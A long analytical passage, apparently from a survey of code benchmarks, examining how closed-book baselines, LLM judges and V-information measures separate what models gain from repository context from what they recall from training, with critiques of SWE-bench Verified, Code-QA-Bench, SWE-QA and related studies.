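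A judge's errors can also distort the gain. LLM judges tend to favour longer and more confident answers, and access to the code may affect both length and confidence. High agreement between the judge and human graders does not rule this out. In Arawjo's simulations with marks from 1 to 5, significance tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

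Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random subset of the answers and to use their marks to correct the judge's, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, applied to the context gain, the calculation is:

corrected gain = judge's gain on all items + average of (human gain − judge's gain) on the subset

For example, if the judge's scores show a gain of 0.36 overall, and the human graders' scores on the subset show a gain 0.05 lower than the judge's on the same subset, the corrected gain is 0.31. The subset must be random, and it should include each chosen item's answers from both conditions. Arawjo's software requires at least 50 items, with at least 15 graded by people.

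### Measuring the gap in bits

Right-or-wrong marking gives a model the same score whether it assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Pointwise V-information avoids this by using the probability itself. It builds on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020), which measures how much of the information in a text a limited family of models, V, can use. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a model that cannot decrypt it can use none of that information.

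Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single items. For an input x with the correct answer y, the formula is:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The first term uses the probability of the correct answer from a model that sees the input, and the second uses the probability from a model that sees an empty input. The result is in bits, and one bit means that the input doubled the probability of the correct answer. Here are two invented items:

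- The probability rises from 0.25 to 0.80: log₂(0.80/0.25) ≈ 1.68 bits.
- The probability rises from 0.70 to 0.80: log₂(0.80/0.70) ≈ 0.19 bits.

The model is equally likely to be right on both with the input, but the input contributed far more to the first. A negative value means the input made the correct answer less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues obtain the two probabilities by fine-tuning (further training) the same model twice, once on inputs paired with their answers and once on empty inputs paired with the same answers. The second copy can learn only how common each answer is. On *LongBench v2*, it would learn that C is correct about 30% of the time. Its probabilities therefore serve as a minimal baseline, much like always guessing the most common label.

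A no-context run uses a pretrained model without this extra training and leaves the question in the prompt. The starting probability then includes whatever the model remembers or can infer from the question. A closer formal match is:

log₂ P(answer | question and code) − log₂ P(answer | question)

The gap in log probability between the two conditions corresponds to conditional V-information, the usable information that an input adds to a baseline input. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops the idea, and *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to test datasets. Results should include the probability the model gives the correct answer without the code, because a small gap can have different causes. If that probability is already 0.95, the code can add at most 0.07 bits. If it is low, a gap near zero means that the model got little help from the code.

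Using prompts instead of fine-tuning also removes the theoretical guarantee that the average over a dataset cannot be negative. The guarantee holds because the family of models always includes one that ignores the input. A prompted model may be unable to ignore a long, distracting file, so its average can fall below zero.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, tested a version that replaces the two fine-tuned models with two prompts, each containing a few worked examples. The researchers considered the estimates stable, with a median correlation of 0.71 between different sets of examples. But the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of cases, so the value for a single item may depend heavily on the examples in the prompt. Their seven datasets covered language tasks and no code, and they turned each answer into a single number to make its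 probability easy to obtain. This would work for multiple-choice questions about code and perhaps for completing a short line. It suits written explanations poorly, because a correct explanation can be worded in many ways and the formula gives the probability of only one.

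## Question answering about code repositories

Models have scored well above zero each time researchers have asked them about well-known repositories without providing the code. The effect of adding the code varies much more. In *Code-QA-Bench*, it raised the average score by more than a third of the full scale. In two benchmarks built from questions developers had posted online, it helped little, and one model did worse with it. Much of this difference probably comes from how the questions were written and how the models were given the code.

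### Questions written from the code

Zhang and colleagues produced each reference answer before its question. They gave a passage of a project's documentation to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which explored the source code and wrote an answer. The agent had to include facts that were not in the passage and to follow the code at least one step further, for example from one function into another that it calls. One model call then compared the answer with the passage. Another compared it with the code stripped of documentation, and deleted claims that the code did not support. After these checks, the agent wrote the question, in about 25 words and without file paths, along with a list of marking points.

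This order makes it likely that the code contains the answer, but it also leads to questions about obscure internals. One question about SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, asks where the function ipartfrac is called and how its data flows through three other functions. The first marking point is that the method cos._eval_rewrite_as_sqrt calls it. General programming knowledge is little help with that, although the three function names in the question reveal part of the chain.

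A program strips docstrings using Python's syntax tree and comments using Python's tokenizer. It also deletes the project's version history. If a function contained only a docstring, the program inserts a statement that does nothing so that the file remains valid Python.

Documentation should make little difference to these 528 "code-derivable" questions, because the audit removed anything that depended on it. To measure what documentation adds, Zhang and colleagues also generated 100 "doc-dependent" questions, ten per repository. The model wrote the reference answers for these from the documentation alone, and there was no audit.

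Four models answered both sets closed-book, with the stripped code, and with the full repository. When they had a repository, they could explore it for up to 60 turns. Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because it comes from a different company than Claude, which wrote the answers.

| Model | Code-derivable: closed-book | Stripped code | Full repository | Doc-dependent: closed-book | Stripped code | Full repository |
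|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.682 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.928 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.639 | 0.859 | 0.950 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.636 | 0.840 | 0.893 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The abstract reports that access to the code raised scores by 0.23 on average, but that figure comes from the doc-dependent questions (0.860 − 0.629). The gain was 0.36 on the code-derivable questions, which are five times as numerous and were designed to test code reading, so 0.36 is the better single figure for what the code contributes. The averages with stripped code are almost identical in the two sets, so nearly all of the difference between the two gains comes from the closed-book scores.

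The models did better closed-book on the doc-dependent questions than on the code-derivable ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because models recall documentation more easily than implementation details, which is plausible, since tutorials and forum answers repeat documentation far more often than source code. But the reference answers also differ. The agent's instructions for the code-derivable set required facts that "can ONLY be known by" reading the source, which makes those answers harder to match for a model that has not read it.

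The models may still remember documentation that has been stripped from the repository. They averaged 0.860 on the doc-dependent questions without it, although the reference answers were written from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models inferred much of the missing information from the structure of the code. But the models could equally have recalled some of it when they saw the functions it described. The further gain of 0.071 from restoring the documentation therefore measures what it adds for models that may already know part of it.

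Restoring the documentation changed the mean on the code-derivable questions by less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues count this as support for their design but acknowledge that the audit makes the result partly self-confirming.

### What a closed-book score of 0.5 contains

A typical closed-book answer was partly right. Depending on the model, between 87% and 97% of the closed-book scores were below 0.70, whereas about half would have been close to 1 if the models had recalled half the answers perfectly and nothing about the others.

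It is unclear how much of the answers' content was correct, because marks for specificity can raise the score. For example, average marks of 2 for accuracy, 1.5 for completeness and 4 for specificity, each out of 5, would give 0.50. Zhang and colleagues publish the separate marks only for the doc-dependent set, so how much specificity raised the 0.500 score is unknown.

The marking points may have the opposite effect. They come from the reference answer, so they can include details that aren't in the question, such as the three type signatures in the xarray example. A model that knew the function well could leave these out and lose marks for completeness.

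Closed-book scores also varied with the type of question, from an average of 0.536 for questions beginning with "why", the highest, to 0.479 for those beginning with "where", the lowest. With the stripped code, the order reversed, and "why" questions averaged 0.837 and "where" questions 0.863. Zhang and colleagues take the closed-book result to confirm that models are most likely to have memorised the reasons behind a design. Guessing explains it at least as well, because a programmer can often think of a sensible reason for a design without having seen the code, but can't deduce which file contains a function.

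*SWE-QA*, whose question types Zhang and colleagues adopted, has a direct-answer condition meant to measure what a model already knows about a repository. The original version has 576 questions about 12 popular Python projects. A GPT-5 judge scored each answer out of 50 for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The table compares direct answers with those of an agent that could search and read the repository. The last two columns count only correctness and completeness, for a maximum of 20.

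| Model | Direct, total | Agent, total | Direct, correctness and completeness | Agent, correctness and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.18 | 47.82 | 12.88 | 18.58 |
| Devstral-Small-1.1 | 37.10 | 39.78 | 12.22 | 14.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 36.78 | 39.04 | 12.16 | 13.52 |
| GPT-4o | 36.08 | 39.54 | 11.60 | 13.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.66 | 38.70 | 11.40 | 13.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.38 | 42.70 | 11.00 | 15.56 |

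About half of a direct score of 38 out of 50 comes from relevance and clarity, and no model averaged below 9.1 out of 10 on either without the repository. An answer can be relevant and clear while being wrong about the code. Because these marks were already near the maximum, they had almost no room to rise when the agent got access. Claude's gain is 19% of the scale on the total and 29% on correctness and completeness alone. The relevance and clarity marks in *SWE-QA* therefore distort both the direct score and the gain, whereas the specificity marks in *Code-QA-Bench* raised the closed-book scores without changing the gain.

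A newer version of *SWE-QA* has 720 questions about 15 projects and a stricter judge. Direct answers from more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 50.80 and 61.41 out of 100, and the best agent scored 70.79. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), which reuses these questions, gives the benchmark's thresholds as 70 for a pass and 50 for a partial pass, so every model's average direct score is a partial pass. Human raters gave GPT-5.1's direct answers a higher overall score than the judge did, 66.43, but only 8.75 out of 20 for correctness and 7.52 for completeness. With an agent, these two scores rose to 13.88 and 13.98.

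Direct answers in the newer version averaged 63 tokens (roughly 50 words), while the reference answers average 267 words. A reply that short can't cover everything in the reference answer, however much the model remembers. The low completeness marks therefore reflect short answers as well as missing knowledge, and the models might have shown more knowledge if the prompt had asked for a longer reply.

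### Two models that tie with the code

Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a "strong code reader, weak memorizer". On the code-derivable questions, it scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 when both were given the stripped code (0.892 and 0.891). It scored lower than Claude closed-book (0.442 against 0.560), and the 95% intervals are far apart. DeepSeek's context gain is therefore 0.450 and Claude's is 0.331.

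DeepSeek and Claude reached the same level with context, but DeepSeek started from a lower closed-book score, so its larger gain doesn't show that it reads code better. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible from that model's closed-book score narrows the difference, to 81% for DeepSeek and 75% for Claude, but still favours DeepSeek. A leaderboard ranked by context gain would therefore favour models with lower closed-book scores.

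Claude's closed-book lead over DeepSeek does not prove that DeepSeek remembers less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead partly to Claude's larger training corpus, though they don't give the size of any model's corpus, and partly to Claude having written the reference answers. The separate marks on the doc-dependent questions allow a rough check of these explanations. Claude led DeepSeek there by 0.62 marks for accuracy, 0.51 for specificity and 0.75 for completeness. Completeness measures how many of the marking points an answer covers, which favours a model that shares the reference author's sense of what matters. Gemini had the highest closed-book accuracy, with 3.28 against Claude's 3.05, but it covered fewer of the marking points, so it may have made fewer mistakes because it made fewer claims.

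Zhang and colleagues consider Claude's advantage from having written the reference answers negligible because DeepSeek matched Claude when given the code. But the two models could also tie if DeepSeek were slightly better at reading code and Claude had a slight advantage as author. The tie is weak evidence about the closed-book condition. Models that can see the same function will tend to report the same facts about it, but when they answer from memory, it matters more which facts each tends to include. Having a different model write the reference answers for a sample of the questions would show how large the effect is.

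No human checked the tasks or the judge's marks. The automatic check of reference answers against the documentation passed 38.4% and found minor discrepancies in the other 61.6%, which stayed in the benchmark. Wrong reference answers could make the gain from context look larger than it is. A model that remembers the correct fact would lose marks, while an agent that explores the code with the same tools used to write the reference answer may repeat the mistake and be marked correct.

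With the stripped code, the range of scores across repositories is only 0.02 to 0.07 within each model, but Zhang and colleagues do not give closed-book scores by repository. Those would show whether the models did better on Django than on less famous projects, as one would expect if memory contributed much.

### Questions that developers asked

*Beyond Code Snippets* presents StackRepoQA, a dataset that pairs 1,318 Stack Overflow questions and their accepted answers with 134 open-source Java projects. The researchers found the questions by searching for each project's name. A Java developer then marked 249 of them as unrelated to the project, and the researchers kept these as controls.

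The evaluation used a sample of 482 questions about 49 projects and tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models also scored the answers from 1 to 10. In the retrieval condition, one agent searched the project's files, a second queried a database of how its classes and methods connect, and the model could also use its own knowledge.

| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
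|---|---|---|
| Unaided, questions about the project | 6.54 | 6.93 |
| Unaided, unrelated questions | 7.48 | 7.06 |
| Unaided, posted before the training cutoff | 6.59 | 6.97 |
| Unaided, posted after the training cutoff | 5.44 | 5.97 |
| With retrieval, questions about the project | 6.95 | 5.20 |

The drop after the cutoff is statistically significant for both models (p = 0.0009 for Claude and 0.0024 for GPT-4o). *Beyond Code Snippets* concludes that memorised Stack Overflow answers account for much of the models' success on older questions. Memorisation probably contributes, since Stack Overflow is a standard source of training data, but how much it contributes is harder to establish.

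Recent questions may simply be harder. Many developers now take routine questions to a chatbot, so those that still reach Stack Overflow are more likely to be ones a chatbot couldn't answer. In *CoReQA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found lower scores on newer GitHub issues, and suggested both exposure in training and growing complexity as reasons.

The retrieval results partly test whether scores fell after the cutoff only because the models had not memorised the newer material. If so, and if the code could make up for that, retrieval should have helped more with the newer questions. For Claude it helped less, adding 0.41 points before the cutoff and 0.24 after it, so the fall grew from 1.15 points to 1.32. Either the newer questions were harder or retrieval often failed to find the relevant code.

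A question from early 2025 may also concern a library version released after the model's training ended. The model was then trained on neither that version nor the forum answer, and both gaps contribute to the fall in its score.

The dates also weaken the comparison. The Stack Overflow archive ends on April 3, 2025, so the questions after the cutoff span less than a year and are probably few. The researchers put GPT-4o's cutoff at June 1, 2024, although they say they used the version released in May 2024. If the true cutoff was earlier, some questions missing from the training data were put in the "before" group, and the real fall could be larger than one point.

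The paper describes five answers that nearly match the accepted one, which is more direct evidence of memorisation. In one, about the database tool Ebean, the model repeated the advice to replace Java's basic number type int with the object type Integer, a standard remedy when a value may be missing. In another, about WireMock, which simulates web services for testing, it used the phrase "Stateful Behaviour", which is WireMock's own name for the feature. Neither is strong evidence that the model recalled the accepted answer. A third example is more suggestive: for a question about JUnit, the model reproduced an explanation of how to test a particular method. But five examples out of 482 questions do not show how often this happened, so they do not support the abstract's claim that high scores "often" resulted from verbatim reproduction.

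Many of the questions may be answerable without the repository. The researchers acknowledge that some concern ordinary use of a library or its configuration. In their example, a developer whose program fails to insert data into a Cassandra database provides the code and the error message. A model could solve a problem like that from the question and a general knowledge of Cassandra. Unaided, the two models averaged 7.27 on the unrelated control questions and 6.73 on those about the projects. The difference was not significant, so knowledge of the 49 projects evidently did not raise the scores.

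Models' scores were also only weakly related to a project's popularity, with correlations to GitHub stars and forks all weaker than 0.22. This is weak evidence against memorisation of the repositories. Models should remember famous projects better than obscure ones, but every project in the dataset had at least 958 stars, so the comparison included no obscure ones.

### When the repository adds nothing

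*Beyond Code Snippets* reports that agents told to ignore their inbuilt knowledge and use only what they retrieved scored 6.11 on questions about the projects, below the 6.54 that Claude scored without a repository. This seems to be the paper's clearest evidence of memorisation. The researchers see it as a sign that the model had memorised many of the question-and-answer pairs.

There are simpler explanations. A model that follows the instruction must set aside its general programming knowledge, including what it knows about Java, along with memory. Retrieval was also limited. The file-searching agent fetched five pieces of text per query, and Claude scored only 5.66 when it used that agent alone. GPT-4o, which was allowed to use its own knowledge, scored 6.93 without retrieval and 5.20 with it. This context gain of −1.7 probably arose because the retrieved material distracted the model,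 or because GPT-4o wrote poor database queries, which Claude is known to write better.

The judging may also undermine the comparison. Claude's unaided answers averaged 5.88 when Claude marked them and 7.21 when GPT-4o did, and the 6.54 is the mean of the two. The researchers used both judges for everything except the part of the study with the restricted agents. Those agents' 6.11 is higher than the unaided score if Claude alone marked them, but well below it if GPT-4o alone did.

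The paper also reports two different scores for agents that could use both retrieval and their own knowledge, 6.07 in the text and 6.95 in a table. The detailed results show that 6.95 is the average for Claude alone and 6.07 is the average for Claude and GPT-4o together. The restricted runs used only Claude, so their score of 6.11 should be compared with 6.95.

Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite GitHub issues from 176 repositories as 1,563 questions, then tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Gemini-1.5 on them. The models averaged 6.37 out of 10 for accuracy without the repository and 6.40 with ten retrieved extracts, a context gain of almost zero.

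They blame the retrieval method, which matched words and cut files into fragments. But retrieval should not have mattered for 44 questions about smaller repositories, where they could put the whole repository into Gemini-1.5's prompt. Accuracy on these questions still rose only from 5.81 to 5.94, though completeness rose from 4.86 to 5.45. The small gain in accuracy could also come from the questions and reference answers. The questions include code that users had pasted into the issue, so even the no-context prompt contained some code. The reference answers summarise other users' comments, which may give advice that appears nowhere in the repository. In that case, even a model that understood the code perfectly would gain little from seeing it.

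These results make a near-zero gain hard to interpret. It could mean that the model remembered the answers, that the questions did not depend on the code, or that the relevant code never reached the model. *Code-QA-Bench* is less prone to the last two problems because its answers come from the code and the agents it tests use the same search tools as the agent that wrote the answers.

### A no-context run used only as a filter

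In *LongCodeBench*, Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) ran a no-context condition to select questions but did not report it as a result. Their question-answering task, LongCodeQA, has 443 four-option questions drawn from GitHub issues in 98 Python repositories. The model receives the full repository in its prompt, up to a million tokens.

While the set was being built, 64% of the generated questions turned out to be answerable from general coding knowledge alone. A model first screened out questions that did not seem to need the repository. GPT-4 then tried the remaining questions without the repository, and those it got right were dropped. The paper does not report no-context scores for the ten models it evaluates.

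Their scores before and after this last filter do show what the dropped questions had contributed. These are for the shortest repositories, with the full code in the prompt:

| Model | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.2% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.5% | 65.5% |

Questions that GPT-4 could answer without the code had also raised the scores of models from other companies, which suggests that many of these questions relied on knowledge the models shared or were simply easy. Rando and colleagues examined 54 of the final questions by hand and judged that 52 needed detailed research in the repository. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often a newer model could answer the questions from memory. Running a newer model on the 443 questions without the code would measure this.

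### Benchmarks from the second half of 2026

The closed-book scores in *Code-QA-Bench* date from May 2026 and appear to be the latest for questions of this kind, but newer models have since replaced the four it tested. Repository benchmarks published since then focus on agents that have access to the code. *RepoProbe* (2026) uses weighted checklists to grade explanations of a codebase against answers that developers accepted. If those answers were public before a model's training cutoff, they raise the same doubts as the Stack Overflow answers.

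*RepoEviAgent* (2026) reports pass rates from 24.85% to 76.35% for five models that explored repositories under identical conditions, and treats the spread as a sign that its questions distinguish well between agents. Part of the spread could come from what each model had learned about the repositories in training. A closed-book run would help to settle this and use few tokens. In the newer version of *SWE-QA*, a direct answer used 94 input tokens on average, while an agent exploring the repository with OpenHands used about 87,000.

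## Code completion and bug location

A question about a repository still makes sense when the repository is missing, but a code completion task does not. The part of the file already written, the prefix, is both the question and some of the code under test, so deleting all the code would delete the question too. Completion therefore has no clean no-context condition, and an experimenter has to choose what to withhold:

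| Withheld | What the model still gets | What can produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The project's other files | The current file up to the cursor | Memory of the project, or clues in the current file |
| The function and its specification | A bug report and the rest of the file | Memory of the function, or inference from the code around it |
| All but the opening lines | The lines just before the missing code | Memory of the text, or a predictable continuation |

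Bug location comes closer than code completion to a true no-context run, because a bug report reads naturally without the code and the model can still try to name the faulty file.

### Withholding the other files

*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a completion that depends on another file. The code to be completed is a test for a class named CaseConverter, and the test's name refers to convert_camel_to_snake. Given only the test file, CodeGen-2B, a small code model, called a nonexistent function of that name. When the prompt also contained the class, the model correctly wrote camel_to_snake.

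The benchmark has about 10,000 such items in four programming languages. Ding and colleagues found them by replacing each import from the same project with an empty class and running a checker that reports undefined names. They kept only the first use of each name, so earlier lines could not reveal it. They also dropped every item that a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, completed correctly from the current file. On the remaining Python items, the larger StarCoder got 8.8% exactly right from the current file alone and 15.7% with code retrieved from other files.

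*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) ran the same baseline on OpenAI's Codex. Codex predicted the next line of Python exactly 33.2% of the time from the current file alone and 37.1% of the time with the best retrieval method. The scores are higher partly because many of the lines do not use code from other files.

This in-file baseline measures how much a completion depends on the rest of the project. It cannot detect memorisation of the current file, because that file is in the prompt with or without the others. A model that had memorised the file would score well in both cases, and its small gain from the other files would look like evidence that they were unnecessary.

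Both teams guarded against memorisation by using projects created in 2023, after the training cutoffs of most of the models they tested. Newer models may well have trained on those projects. Their in-file scores on *CrossCodeEval* could therefore test memory, since a name like `camel_to_snake` is hard to guess when the test's name suggests something else.

Ding and colleagues also published counts of the items whose results changed between conditions, but these counts look unreliable. StarCoder completed 235 Python items correctly from the current file alone and 419 with retrieved code, yet only 43 items were correct both times. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 37 of the 2,665 items by chance (235 × 419/2,665). The overlap should be far larger for the same model on the same items, so the analysis may have paired results from different items.

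### Naming the buggy file

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 GitHub issues from 12 Python repositories, and a model normally receives both the issue and the repository. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the project's name and the issue text, and asked for the path of the file that needed fixing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file changed in the real fix.

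Some issues make it easy to guess which file contains the bug. In one, a scikit-learn user reports that RidgeClassifierCV rejects a parameter called store_cv_values, and includes an example that begins "from sklearn import linear_model". A programmer who had never opened the repository might correctly guess sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py. Liang and colleagues therefore report a second score that leaves out issues containing a file path or an import statement. They detected these with simple rules, so the remaining issues can still contain class names that hint at the file.

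They ran the same test on five comparison sets. The first is a random sample of SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, and the second is a set of newer issues from the same 12 repositories. The third covers seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The last two are RefactorBench, whose tasks are instructions to restructure code, and an internal Microsoft benchmark in C#. The averages below are calculated from the ten models' published scores.

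| Set | Tasks | Average | o3 | Tasks without a path or import | Average | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 76% | 365 | 58.5% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5% | 69% | 158 | 56.8% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 50.0% | 59% | 160 | 39.0% | 50% |
| Seven other Python projects | 245 | 50.4% | 55% | 182 | 37.4% | 47% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 34.2% | 43% | 38 | 32.7% | 42% |
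| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 25.1% | 30% | 64 | 12.1% | 18% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on the seven other projects, but its chart shows 56%, for Claude Opus 4.)

On its own, o3's 76% score is weak evidence that it memorised the benchmark's issues. A model that knows how the Django repository is organised can often infer the faulty file from the symptoms, even if it has never seen the issue. We also don't know what a model with no memory of these projects would score.

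The evidence for memorisation therefore comes from comparing scores between sets. Skill at reading bug reports should work about equally well on similar tasks, so a much higher score on SWE-bench suggests that the models were trained on its items. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised particular SWE-bench issues and are also biased towards the benchmark's 12 repositories.

The paper's own results are evidence against the repository bias. If the models knew those 12 repositories unusually well, they should have done better on new issues from them than on issues from other projects. The averages were almost the same, 50.0% and 50.4%, and stayed close after the filter, at 39.0% and 37.4%.

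The models also show little sign of having memorised Verified more than the rest of SWE-bench. Liang and colleagues say that every model did best on Verified, but GPT-4o's May 2024 version scored 62% there and 66% on the other SWE-bench tasks. After the filter, the average difference is under two points, and four of the ten models do no better on Verified. Clearer issue descriptions might explain this small difference, because expert reviewers removed vague ones when they selected Verified's 500 tasks.

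The 17-point average drop from Verified to newer issues in the same repositories is better evidence of memorisation. Filtering out issues that mention a path increases the drop to 19.5 points, so those issues do not explain it. For o3 alone the drop is also 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 25 if the tasks are independent. Either exposure to the old issues and their fixes or a harder set of new issues would produce such a drop.

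### Are the sets equally hard?

Liang and colleagues checked two signs of difficulty, the number of source files in the repository and the length of the issue.

| Set | Average number of files | Average issue length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 764 | 451 |
| SWE-bench C# | 717 | 586 |
| RefactorBench | 1,149 | 15 |

RefactorBench is clearly not comparable, as they acknowledge, because an instruction of about ten words gives a model little information. The models scored 42 points lower on the C# tasks than on Verified, even though the two match on both measures. But neither measure captures how easy a path is to guess. C# code often sits in deeply nested folders with long names, and the answer has to match every part of the path. The models may also have seen less C# than Python.

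There are no such figures for the newer issues or the seven other Python projects, where they would matter most. The one possible comparison is reassuring, since the share of issues that mention a path or an import is 27% in Verified and 26% in each of the other two sets.

Other differences could still affect the scores. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, whose folder names closely follow its features, and Liang and colleagues do not break the newer issues down by repository. PyTorch has thousands of Python files, which makes an exact match harder. A fix that changes several files allows several correct answers, and the number may differ between sets. File names also change. The scikit-learn developers later renamed ridge.py to _ridge.py, so a model could identify the right module but be marked wrong for giving its name from the wrong period.

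Running the models with context on each set would be the most direct check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with access to the repository found the right file for 90% of the Verified issues and 80% of the newer ones. About 10 of the 17 points could then be due to difficulty, leaving 7 for memory. If the models did equally well on both sets, memory would be the more likely explanation for the whole drop. Liang and colleagues did not run this condition, so their study gives no figure for context gain.

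The drop could also understate the effect of memory. Most of the newer issues date from after SWE-bench was collected in 2023, but some models trained on later data and may have seen some of these issues too.

### Rewriting a function and continuing a fix

In the second task, Liang and colleagues removed every function that the real fix had changed and asked eight models to write them again. The prompt contained the issue and the rest of the file. It gave each missing function's name and location, but no parameters or documentation. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the corrected function, a form of n-gram overlap. Results for four of the models are:

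| Set | Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% | 18.5% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 28.7% | 16.4% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 18.2% | 11.1% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Seven other Python projects | 13.9% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| RefactorBench | 18.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| SWE-bench C# | 16.4% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 9.8% |

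Claude Opus 4's overlap falls by nearly half from Verified to the newer issues. This fits memorisation, since it seems unlikely that a model would write twice as much matching text just because the older issues were easier. The pattern does not hold for every model. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini had their highest overlap on the C# benchmark, which Liang and colleagues describe as internal, although its tasks come from repositories that may well be public.

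The models may have remembered the faulty code rather than the fix. A fix usually changes only a few lines of a function, so a model that had learned the old, faulty version would match most of the corrected one. Liang and colleagues measured this by subtracting the overlap with the faulty version from the overlap with the corrected version. For Claude Opus 4 on Verified, the difference was 6.2 points. Its answers therefore overlapped about 29% with the faulty code, and most of the 34.9% overlap with the corrected code could come from knowing the repository before the fix. The remaining 6.2 points do not prove recall of the fix, because a model that solves the problem from the issue text will also write something closer to the correction than to the bug.

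On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote functions closer to the faulty version. Liang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the fixes were not in the training data. The result also suggests that the models had learned the old functions, which would be knowledge of the repository rather than recall of the benchmark items.

The third task removes the issue text as well. The model receives the lines before each part of the code that the fix changed, and continues from there. A benchmark task counts as compromised if the model reproduces at least one of the changed parts exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.

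Liang and colleagues regard this as direct evidence of memorisation, but they ran the task only on Verified, so there is no match rate on unseen code to compare it with. Exact matches are common even in code that a model has never seen. Codex predicted 33.2% of next lines exactly in *RepoBench*, whose test projects did not exist when OpenAI trained it. The comparison is loose. A fix may be harder to match than a single line, because some fixes run to many lines and nothing in the prefix indicates that the model should write the corrected code instead of the bug. But a fix with several parts gives the model several chances to match, and some parts may be as short as an import. Running the task on the newer issues would provide a baseline. Reporting match rates by length would also help, since ten lines are much less likely to match by chance than one.

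The second and third tasks also rank the models differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had higher overlap than GPT-4.1 when rewriting functions (18.5% against 8.3%), but GPT-4.1 had more exact matches when continuing a prefix (17.4% against 12.3%). Writing style may partly explain this, because the overlap score is divided by the length of the model's answer. A model that adds comments or extra checks therefore scores lower even if it has memorised just as much.

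### Finding functions from a description

*LONGCODEU* tests models on finding functions in long code, and Li and colleagues ran a no-context control on two of its eight tasks. In code unit semantic analysis, the model receives a description of a function and must return its full source. In a form of dependency relation analysis, the model also receives a description of a function but must return the source of the other functions that the described function calls. In one example, the described function is `list`, which returns records from an online service as a list, and the answer includes the function `stream`.

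Li and colleagues ran the control on a small number of older repositories that the models had probably seen in training, rather than on the benchmark's own, which all date from after June 2024. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o all scored much lower without the code than with it, but the results were published only as a bar chart without exact values. For scale, GPT-4o scored 86.8 out of 100 on the first task and 48.9 on the second with the benchmark's own code in the prompt.

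The control uses older repositories, which the models are likely to have seen in training, so it is close to a worst case for memorisation. If memory contributes little there, it should contribute less on code written after the models were trained. But the control does not measure memorisation in the benchmark itself, and Li and colleagues do not say how many repositories or items they used.

Both tasks use CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are in wording, syntax and data flow. A model can therefore score points without having memorised the reference code. For example, if a description asks for a function that averages the positive numbers in a list, most programmers will filter the list, add up what is left and divide by the count. A model that does the same will match much of the reference, whether or not it has seen the repository.

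The second task is harder to pass by guessing. A returned function scores zero unless its name is among the correct ones, and a description rarely reveals the names of the functions the code calls. A high no-context score on this task would therefore be stronger evidence of memorisation than the same score on the first.

Because of these floors, even the low no-context scores overstate how much the models remembered word for word. Li and colleagues could have estimated the floor by also running the control on the benchmark's newer repositories.

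However, a low score does not rule out looser forms of memory. Reproducing a whole function from its description is hard, and a model that fails may still be able to describe what the function does or identify it when shown the code.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks as one reason. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

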